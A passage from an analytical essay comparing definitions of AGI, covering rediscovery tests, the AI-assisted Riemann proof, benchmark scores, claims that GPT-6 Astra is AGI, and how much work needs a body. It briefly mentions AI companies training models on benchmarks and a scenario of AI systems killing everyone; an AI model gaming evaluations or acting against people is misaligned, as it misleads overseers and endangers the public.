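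The cutoff affects how hard the test is. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, so the system would start with two of his main insights. With a cutoff at the end of 1911, it could also read his early calculation of how gravity bends light. It would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which Einstein didn't complete until 1915.

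*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version, in which an AI has to rediscover a known breakthrough independently. Candidates include relativity, evolution and quantum mechanics. The AI can ask for experiments that would have been possible at the time, and people supply the results. This makes the test suitable for theories that, unlike general relativity, grew out of a long series of observations.

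### Which steps of research need hands

Kitano illustrates research as problem-solving with Shinya Yamanaka's discovery of how to turn adult cells back into stem cells. The project can be divided into six steps.

| Step | In Yamanaka's project | Physical action? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an adult cell return to a stem-cell state? | No |
| Hypothesis | A few proteins that control genes could send it back, and databases suggest candidates | No |
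| Design | Choose which combinations of candidates to test | No |
| Experiment | Introduce them into cells, grow the cells and observe what they become | Yes |
| Analysis | Work out which proteins are necessary (there were four) | No |
| Judgement of importance | Recognise the value for medicine and choose what to study next | No |

Only one of the six steps needs hands, but it may take up most of the time. If a share *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, then

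speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes 60 per cent of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes the other 40 per cent. Even if AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person, the project goes only about 2.5 times as fast. Amodei accepts that there are such limits. Cells and animals take time to grow, some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and trials on people can take years.

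The formula assumes that the AI runs the same experiments a human team would. If it chose them well enough to need only half as many, the project in the example would go nearly five times as fast. Amodei expects most of the gain in biology to come from this kind of ingenuity. As evidence, he points out that the same few people often make several major discoveries, and that about 25 years passed between scientists noticing CRISPR in bacteria and realising they could use it to edit genes. The first point is less convincing than the second, because successful scientists may make further discoveries partly thanks to better funding and staff.

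Karnofsky calls full automation the weakest point of his argument. If AI could do 99 per cent of what science requires, the remaining 1 per cent, such as running experiments or getting regulators to approve them, might hold up the rest. He replies that AI would not have to automate every field. Better computers, solar panels, space probes, and mining and manufacturing robots might be enough to set off explosive growth. But someone has to build all of these, so his reply supports the case for PASTA more than the case for a system limited to thought.

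Discoveries can also begin in the physical step of an experiment. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of chemicals, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa investigated the film, which led to plastics that conduct electricity and eventually to a Nobel Prize. An AI that received only the measurements it had asked for might never have learned about the film. Kitano proposes that robots routinely produce such unexpected results by deliberately trying conditions as much as 1,000 times outside the normal range.

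### Proofs in mathematics and computer science

The strongest evidence that AI is approaching this threshold comes from mathematics, which requires no laboratory work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It is equivalent to saying that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard smooth estimate by at most a constant multiple of √x log x.

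Alpöge supplied the strategy: he had seen two very different ideas work together in a simplified "toy setting", and he steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One obstacle was that Stepanov's older proof of a related result depends on counting repeated zeros of a function, and doing the same for whole numbers would require something like differentiating them. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, and Alpöge expected that one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

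The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the logic. Two of those programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

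Understanding the proof is taking longer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported that his own computer check found no errors in the 175,187 files. He also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft still relies on thirteen statements that are proved in the Lean code but not in the guide. Kitano's standard includes explaining a discovery to people, so by that standard the work was unfinished even though the theorem was certain.

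AI has also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantage of quantum computers. The proof shows that a quantum computer usually cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

There have been other successes. Williams reports that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

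In each case, though, people had posed the question, which Hassabis considers the hardest part of science. In the conversation with Manyika, which appeared before these proofs, he said that coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem. The November proof is an extraordinary example of solving a difficult problem. It also involved some conjecture on a smaller scale, which is easier than choosing the goal, because a long proof requires many guesses about which intermediate results are true and useful. Claude's √X was one of these guesses.

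### Results in the laboratory

Much of what AI has done for experimental science so far depends on data that people had already collected. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known example. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, too many to try one by one. AlphaFold learned which shapes are plausible from about 150,000 structures that biologists had determined through three or four decades of lab work with expensive equipment. It then predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins within a year, without new experiments.

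This kind of success is possible only where the measurements exist. Amodei's counterexample is particle physics, where researchers have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A more intelligent theorist might do little better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Other systems run the experiments themselves. Adam, a robot that Kitano describes as the first to close the loop between forming hypotheses and testing them, searched for the genes that encode certain enzymes in yeast. Its successor, Eve, screened existing drugs for use against neglected diseases and found that TP-470, originally a cancer drug, was effective against malaria. Another robotic system found good conditions for growing retinal cells for medical use from among 200 million possible combinations. It avoided testing them all by using a statistical method that chooses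 each new test based on earlier results.

Kitano calls the robot scientists Adam and Eve automated but not autonomous, because people had specified the problem and the procedure in detail. Today's models might be able to do some of that work, and the equipment may not be the main obstacle. Kitano cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers, which found that commercially available robots could have carried out 86 to 89 per cent of the experimental protocols. Connecting the machines so that they can complete a whole project is harder, and a project that needs even one of the remaining protocols could still be delayed.

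These laboratory systems predate the models behind the 2026 proofs, so they are a poor guide to what an AI scientist with a modern laboratory could do now. But they show that a machine can test its own hypotheses when each test gives a clear result. Pushmeet Kohli (2026), who works on science at Google DeepMind, still described current AI systems as "a tool in the hands of scientists".

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

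The main objection to treating the proofs as a sign of general scientific ability is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can test a proposed proof quickly, cheaply and conclusively. A biologist who has to grow cells for a week before each result can complete about fifty rounds of trial and error a year, and the results may be hard to interpret. Because AI systems learn largely by trial and error, they may become brilliant at mathematics while remaining mediocre at biology.

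Kitano made a similar point in 2021 about board games, which AI had already mastered. He gave three reasons why science is harder: the range of possible hypotheses is open-ended, existing knowledge is imprecise and often wrong, and testing an idea is slow and expensive. Mathematics has the first difficulty in common with other sciences but largely lacks the other two. The Riemann proof is therefore good evidence that AI can search an open-ended range of ideas, which skeptics could reasonably doubt when its main successes were in chess and Go. The proof is only weak evidence that AI can cope with bad data or scarce experiments.

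*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who draws a broader conclusion. He thinks the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has likewise argued from mathematics to AI development. Yudkowsky adds that earlier proofs might have come from problems that happened to suit AI, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This answers the worry about cherry-picked problems within mathematics. However, he limits his conclusion to things that can be tested, and the objection is about fields where testing is difficult.

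A better reply is that uncheckable fields can become checkable. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding met these conditions only because biologists had spent decades collecting structures. Hassabis hopes to build a simulated cell accurate enough for AI to explore ideas on a computer, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in a laboratory, and to use real experiments only to confirm the results. Robots could also make real experiments easier to interpret by performing them the same way each time and recording every step.

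This reply is persuasive for many questions in biology. Scientists can test whether a drug kills a parasite in a dish almost as well as they can check a proof, though the test takes longer. The reply is less persuasive when the outcome takes decades to appear, as with a treatment for ageing, or when a simulator would have to include the mechanism that scientists are trying to discover.

The ability to judge which findings matter is even harder to test. Karnofsky suggests training AI judges to recognise original papers by how often later researchers cited them. Kitano warns that citation counts can favour short-term popularity, and that important discoveries sometimes depend on a series of earlier ones that looked insignificant at the time. A judge trained on citations might learn to discard those earlier discoveries.

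Scientists now know which ideas of 1910 were worth pursuing, so the tests that Hassabis and Benrimoh and colleagues propose can score an AI's judgement without waiting decades to see which ideas succeed. But modern training text contains many descriptions of general relativity, so a fair test requires training a new model only on old documents. There are far fewer of those, and a model might fail only because it had too little training text.

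## AGI as AI that can do all cognitive work

People who say AGI without defining it usually mean AI that can do every kind of cognitive work, such as bookkeeping, drafting contracts and managing projects. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, says the most common meaning is AI that is more generally capable than skilled people at most cognitive tasks. This third threshold includes science and everything else a person could do remotely at a computer.

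### Why cognitive work is the usual choice

This definition fits the ordinary idea of intelligence, which is about thinking rather than strength or dexterity. People don't consider a physicist less intelligent for being unable to walk. The definition also suits the word "general" better than definitions based on AI research or science, because a system would have to handle angry customers and disorganized accounts as well as equations.

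Breadth and skill both come in degrees, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but Todd gives a reason for drawing the line at human ability. AI that is narrower than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an expansion of the workforce. Todd thinks this could lead to explosive economic growth or to people losing control of their future.

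AI could also take over cognitive work quickly. A company that wants AI to repair roofs has to wait for someone to build the robots, but an insurer that wants AI to process claims already has the computers. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a "drop-in remote worker", which Todd explains as an AI that you can hire for almost any remote job, including scientific research. Employers could judge it the way they judge a new recruit who works from home.

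Remote work is a smaller category than office work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks. A head teacher draws up budgets and timetables at a desk but also has to calm an upset parent at the school gate, so the school would still need a head teacher even if AI could do all of the desk work.

### How the wordings differ

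The "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter includes physical labour, so whether a system without robots could do "most" of it depends on how much of the economy is cognitive. If cognitive work made up 60 per cent of economic value, a system that beat people at nine-tenths of it would cover 54 per cent of the total and meet the definition. The same system would fall short, at 45 per cent, if cognitive work made up only half. Todd takes the Charter to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which is much stricter than "most".

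*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines "Competent AGI" as AI that performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and assessing its own work. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. According to Aguilera Briones, the Competent level matches most earlier conceptions of AGI.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have", and Demis Hassabis uses AGI in much the same sense. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, also uses a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", for an artificial agent that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as Mozart's compositions,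 which a minimal AGI would not have to match.

The AI Futures Project uses the most demanding wording. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must match the best human professionals at "virtually all cognitive tasks".

The choice of which humans to compare a system with can, by itself, greatly change how much the system must be able to do. Suppose that 1,000 of a town's 100,000 adults practise tax law, and that each of them is better at it than any adult who doesn't. The table gives the number of adults a system would have to equal or beat at tax law under each standard.

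| Standard | Definition that uses it or comes close | Adults to equal or beat, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Minimal AGI | 50,000 |
| Typical tax lawyer | Competent AGI | 99,500 |
| 90th percentile of tax lawyers | Expert AGI | 99,900 |
| 99th percentile of tax lawyers | Virtuoso AGI | 99,990 |
| Best tax lawyer | TED-AI | 100,000 |

A system could therefore outperform 99 per cent of the town and still be worse than every tax lawyer in it. Because employers hire specialists, Todd finds comparisons with randomly chosen people uninteresting.

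### Scoring a system like a person

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues from October 2025, measures AGI by a battery of mental tests instead of by job performance. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory. The definition has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

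| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
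| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain is divided into smaller abilities with their own points. General knowledge, for example, has five subjects worth 2 points each, and one of its common-sense questions is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the kinds of task a system has to solve instead of giving a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. Anyone can check by hand whether a system solves these tasks.

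The equal weights are meant to reward breadth, but the total doesn't show how much a single gap can matter. A system with full marks in everything except long-term memory storage, where it scored zero, would get 90 per cent, yet it would be like an employee who forgets each morning everything they learned the day before. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero. So 57 per cent is a useful summary of GPT-5's profile, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57 per cent of the way to AGI.

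The tests also reward different things than work does. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has people's underlying abilities, and worry that broader tasks let it make up for a missing one. An employer may not care whether a system has an ability or makes up for lacking it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that as long as a system can learn and adapt, it is a detail whether its memory is part of the model or a scratchpad on which it writes things down. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their score does not directly predict automation and describe its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

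Both results are out of date. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only the two models. Todd, writing when GPT-5.4 was current, expected newer systems to do better, especially at memory, but doubted that they would reach 100 per cent. He also guessed that a system with a perfect score might still fall short of AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

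### Google DeepMind's measurement framework

Burnell and colleagues published a rival framework in March 2026 that also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

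Evaluators first give the system a wide variety of tasks for each faculty. The questions are private, so the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party checks the results. Evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not add up the ten resulting percentiles, so a weakness in memory, for example, remains visible even if the system is strong in mathematics.

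One of Burnell and colleagues' example profiles belongs to a system above the human median in all ten faculties. Most people would fail this test of human-level intelligence. Half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true figure would be higher, though still well below half. But the comparison is with the general public, so a system could pass and still not be good enough for a skilled job. Burnell and colleagues say that even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny.

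Their paper profiles only hypothetical systems. There were no good tests for metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition, and many existing tests were public, so models might have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to fill the gaps.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Brockman said at a press briefing (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes The New Stack's account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the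 term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Brockman was no more specific in his Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is a prediction about what people will call AGI, and no one can check it without knowing their thresholds.

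On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Huang credited Astra and promised 400,000 more processors for training and running AI. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that he thought AGI had been achieved. In 2024, according to Huxiu, he had expected AGI within five years if it meant AI that could pass nearly every human exam.

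AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint about Huang and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang sells the hardware and Brockman's company sells the model, which is a good reason to ask for a test, though it doesn't make the claim false.

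The results AGI Society collected are uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which Huxiu describes as closer to real office processes. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited the model with handling demanding professional work with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Astra may well have outperformed every other model while still failing a large share of the tasks.

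### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and plan a series of moves. ARC Prize, which developed the games, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

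The set-ups use different harnesses, which are the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the thoughts it writes down as notes. The second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning.

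OpenAI had explained in July why this matters, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly at the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the model could no longer see its earliest moves either. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

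The harness affected Astra's scores much more than reasoning effort did. Across six effort levels, its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the second. The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the highest effort level, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent.

The right score depends on whether AGI is supposed to be a model or a complete system. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

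For a definition about work, the higher score seems more relevant, since an employer would use the whole system. The set-up behind that score is also closer to the conditions for the human players, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. In that set-up, Astra at its highest effort level used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize, which had recruited about 500 members of the public for the comparison, had expected people to stay ahead of AI in this kind of efficiency.

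Even so, Astra has matched people's efficiency only at learning these games, while ARC Prize's definition requires matching it at learning *any* skill. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tried a more direct approach by giving AI models work that Epoch's staff do. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it would apply to a person. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent of the available marks.

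In a second round in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

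They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be the most serious weakness for a remote worker, because a system that can't recognize its own poor work can't judge when to try again or ask for help. It is a failure of metacognition, one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues could not find adequate tests.

In the November results, Fable 5.2 earned most of the marks but completed none of the tasks to an employee's standard. Whether AI can do most of Epoch's work or none of it therefore depends on whether we count marks or finished tasks. Employers usually care about finished tasks, though a report that is 82 per cent right can still save its author a lot of time.

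Epoch is a small research organisation with highly skilled staff, so falling short there doesn't show that the same models would fail at routine office work. But the gap between its findings and benchmark results is probably real. Hong and colleagues give three reasons: benchmark developers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and AI companies sometimes train their models for the tests.

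Running a business is a harder test because it requires making many small decisions over weeks and dealing with people who may be trying to cheat. In 2025, Anthropic's Project Vend had a Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, but employees talked it into discounts and the shop lost money. In 2026, Todd still listed managing a vending machine in the face of scammers among the things that AI did worse than almost anyone. Today's models are far more capable than the one in the 2025 trial, so the experiment is better evidence of what such work demands than of what AI can now do.

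### Jaggedness and "virtually all"

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. An AI can beat experts at one task and fail at another that people find easy. Performance is uneven even between subjects in which AI is very strong. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

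The models' weaknesses also change over time. Todd wrote that leading models could not even finish a children's Pokémon game, but by July OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed. Mollick found in November that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which made them harder to describe. He judged the model to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", by a definition that requires AI to match most human experts in most of the intellectual work that people do on computers.

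Jaggedness makes it very hard to certify that a system can do "virtually all cognitive tasks." An evaluator can learn a lot about a person from a few tests, because someone who can write a good legal brief can almost certainly also follow simple instructions. Success at one task is much weaker evidence that a jagged system can do another, so the evaluator has to test many more tasks.

Suppose that "virtually all" means 99 per cent, and that an evaluator could draw tasks at random from everything people do at computers. A system that can do only 99 per cent of them has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of passing *n* tests in a row. To bring that below 5 per cent, the evaluator needs

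n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

A system would have to pass about 300 tests without failing any before an evaluator could be 95 per cent confident that it can do more than 99 per cent of cognitive tasks. Testing would be a very large undertaking if each test were a week-long project that an expert had to grade by hand. There is also no complete list of cognitive tasks to draw the tests from. In practice, evaluators choose tasks that are easy to set and mark, which are also the ones AI companies can most easily train for.

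A small share of failures can also affect a large share of jobs. If each job consists of 20 different tasks and AI can do 95 per cent of all tasks, with the failures scattered at random, it can do every task in only about 36 per cent of jobs (0.95²⁰). In the rest, a person still has to do at least one task. If the failures were concentrated in a few occupations, AI could do every task in far more jobs.

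### The argument that AGI is already here

Some people think these demands have become unreasonable. *2026: This is AGI*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and declares that AI agents able to work for a long time already have it. In its example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. Working without a script, the agent searches job profiles, finds that titles reveal little, switches to conference talks and social media, and after 31 minutes produces one promising candidate and a draft email.

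This is a fair description of general intelligence in the everyday sense, and agents have improved considerably since Sequoia published it. But the definition doesn't say how often an agent can fail and still count as AGI, even though Sequoia concedes that agents "still fail" and sometimes head confidently down the wrong path. Sequoia also invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in whether agents count as AGI.

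Forrester, a consultancy, accepts that Huang's claim sounded like marketing but argues that AGI has arrived anyway, at a barely competent level. It accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but he replied to Huang with ten tasks from a bet instead. Several of these look to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI. AGI Society explains that Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed the ten tasks and agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

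The complaint has some merit, because a critic who can always choose a new test never has to concede. But several definitions predate Astra and have not changed since, including the one in OpenAI's Charter (2018) and the Competent level (2023). Neither comes with a test that would show whether a system meets it, and Epoch's results suggest that the best systems are still below a skilled professional in at least some kinds of work. TED-AI is further off, since it would require systems to equal the best professionals in nearly every kind of work.

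A better argument that AGI is already here is that people's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant surgeon may be hopeless at managing money, but we still consider the surgeon generally intelligent. Requiring AI to have no serious weakness holds it to a standard that no person meets. This is a good reason to call today's systems general, but it gives little reason to expect them to replace workers. An employer can make up for one person's weaknesses by hiring someone else, while copies of the same AI all have the same weaknesses.

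Todd objects to declaring AGI now because, if life then goes on much as before, people may conclude that AGI was never very important. That would leave them less prepared for a system that really could do almost everything a person can do at a computer.

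## AGI as AI and robots that can do all work, including physical labour

The broadest threshold adds physical labour to cognitive work. AI would reach it when, with the help of robots, it could do every job that people do, including nursing, plumbing and picking fruit.

### Why physical work matters

The argument for this threshold concerns economic dependence more than intelligence. As long as an economy needs people for physical work, they have some say in how they are treated. The computer scientist David Duvenaud said on the podcast of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI that did all cognitive work would weaken that protection, but the economy would still need people to lay cables and drive ambulances.

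AI systems depend on people to make their chips, repair the buildings that house them, and supply their electricity. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that if AI systems killed everyone before they could do this work themselves, they would also bring about their own end. Anyone who worries about human extinction therefore has a reason to ask when AI could sustain itself without people.

Reaching the threshold wouldn't necessarily leave everyone unemployed. A post from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, cites the law of comparative advantage, by which two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided their relative strengths differ. If a robot is a hundred times as productive as a person at making chips but only twice as productive at cleaning, its owner may do best to keep it making chips and pay a person to clean. But the cleaner's wage might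 not be enough to live on. The economist Robin Hanson writes in the same post that technologists expect machines eventually to do almost all jobs for less than a person needs to survive.

### How much work needs a body

The best-known estimate dates from the pandemic, when *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) calculated that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46 per cent of wages. Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a database of surveys about what each occupation involves. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers were outdoors every day or operating vehicles or machinery was very important to the job. They then weighted the occupations by how many people they employ.

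Dingel and Neiman call their estimate that 37 per cent of jobs can be done from home an upper bound, because they excluded only jobs with features that clearly prevent it. They counted 98 per cent of teachers as able to work from home, as many were doing in April 2020. Without teachers, the share would fall by about six percentage points. When they instead judged each occupation by hand, they got 32 per cent of jobs and 42 per cent of wages. The share varies between countries, from less than a quarter in Mexico and Turkey to more than 40 per cent in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

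At least 54 per cent of American wages go to jobs that people can't do entirely from home. If we measure value by American wages and count only whole jobs, a system without a body couldn't do "most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's definition requires, however clever it was.

Many of those jobs include some computer work, so Epoch AI counted tasks instead. It had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET and found that people could do 34 per cent of them remotely. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 per cent of occupations. Epoch AI suggests that Dingel and Neiman's figure is higher partly because people accepted worse service during the pandemic. The 13 per cent figure seems the better guide to how many occupations AI could take over completely, although it is a share of occupations, not of workers.

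How much the remaining physical work would hold back the economy depends on how well cognitive work can substitute for it. Epoch AI models this with a standard production function. Leaving out a constant for technology, it is

Y = [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, R is remote work, N is all other work, α is the weight on remote work (0.34), and ρ measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. We can set R, N and Y to 1 for today's economy. In Epoch AI's pessimistic case, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

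Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

If AI made remote work practically unlimited, 0.34/R would approach zero and output would level off at 1/0.66, about 1.5 times today's level. If half of the displaced remote workers took physical jobs, N would rise by about a quarter and output would reach nearly double today's level. Any further growth would require more physical workers, human or robotic, or better use of them.

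Epoch AI considers this case unrealistic and expects thinking to replace physical labour much more easily, which could make the economy more than ten times as large. It points out that American output fell by only about 9 per cent in early 2020, although roughly a third of workers had moved to remote work. That is weak evidence that thinking can replace physical labour, because the people who went home were largely those whose work suited it, while many nurses, drivers and farm workers kept going to work. Dingel and Neiman themselves warn that remote and in-person jobs probably depend on each other.

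### The employment test and the coffee test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. Machines would pass the employment test if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure their progress. His sample of 22 jobs from an American employment website included paralegal and geographer but also roofer's helper, dishwasher and home health aide. Nilsson's reply to colleagues who might find this too difficult was that "humans do all of those things".

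MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) notes that Nilsson later required only that machines be able to automate the jobs, not that they actually do them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. No person could pass them all, but MIRI thinks many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each.

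Nilsson also cared how machines passed his test. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him arguing for general-purpose systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each. An economy run by thousands of specialised machines might need no workers and still contain nothing that Nilsson would have called human-level AI. It would still meet the threshold for someone who cares about whether the economy depends on people.

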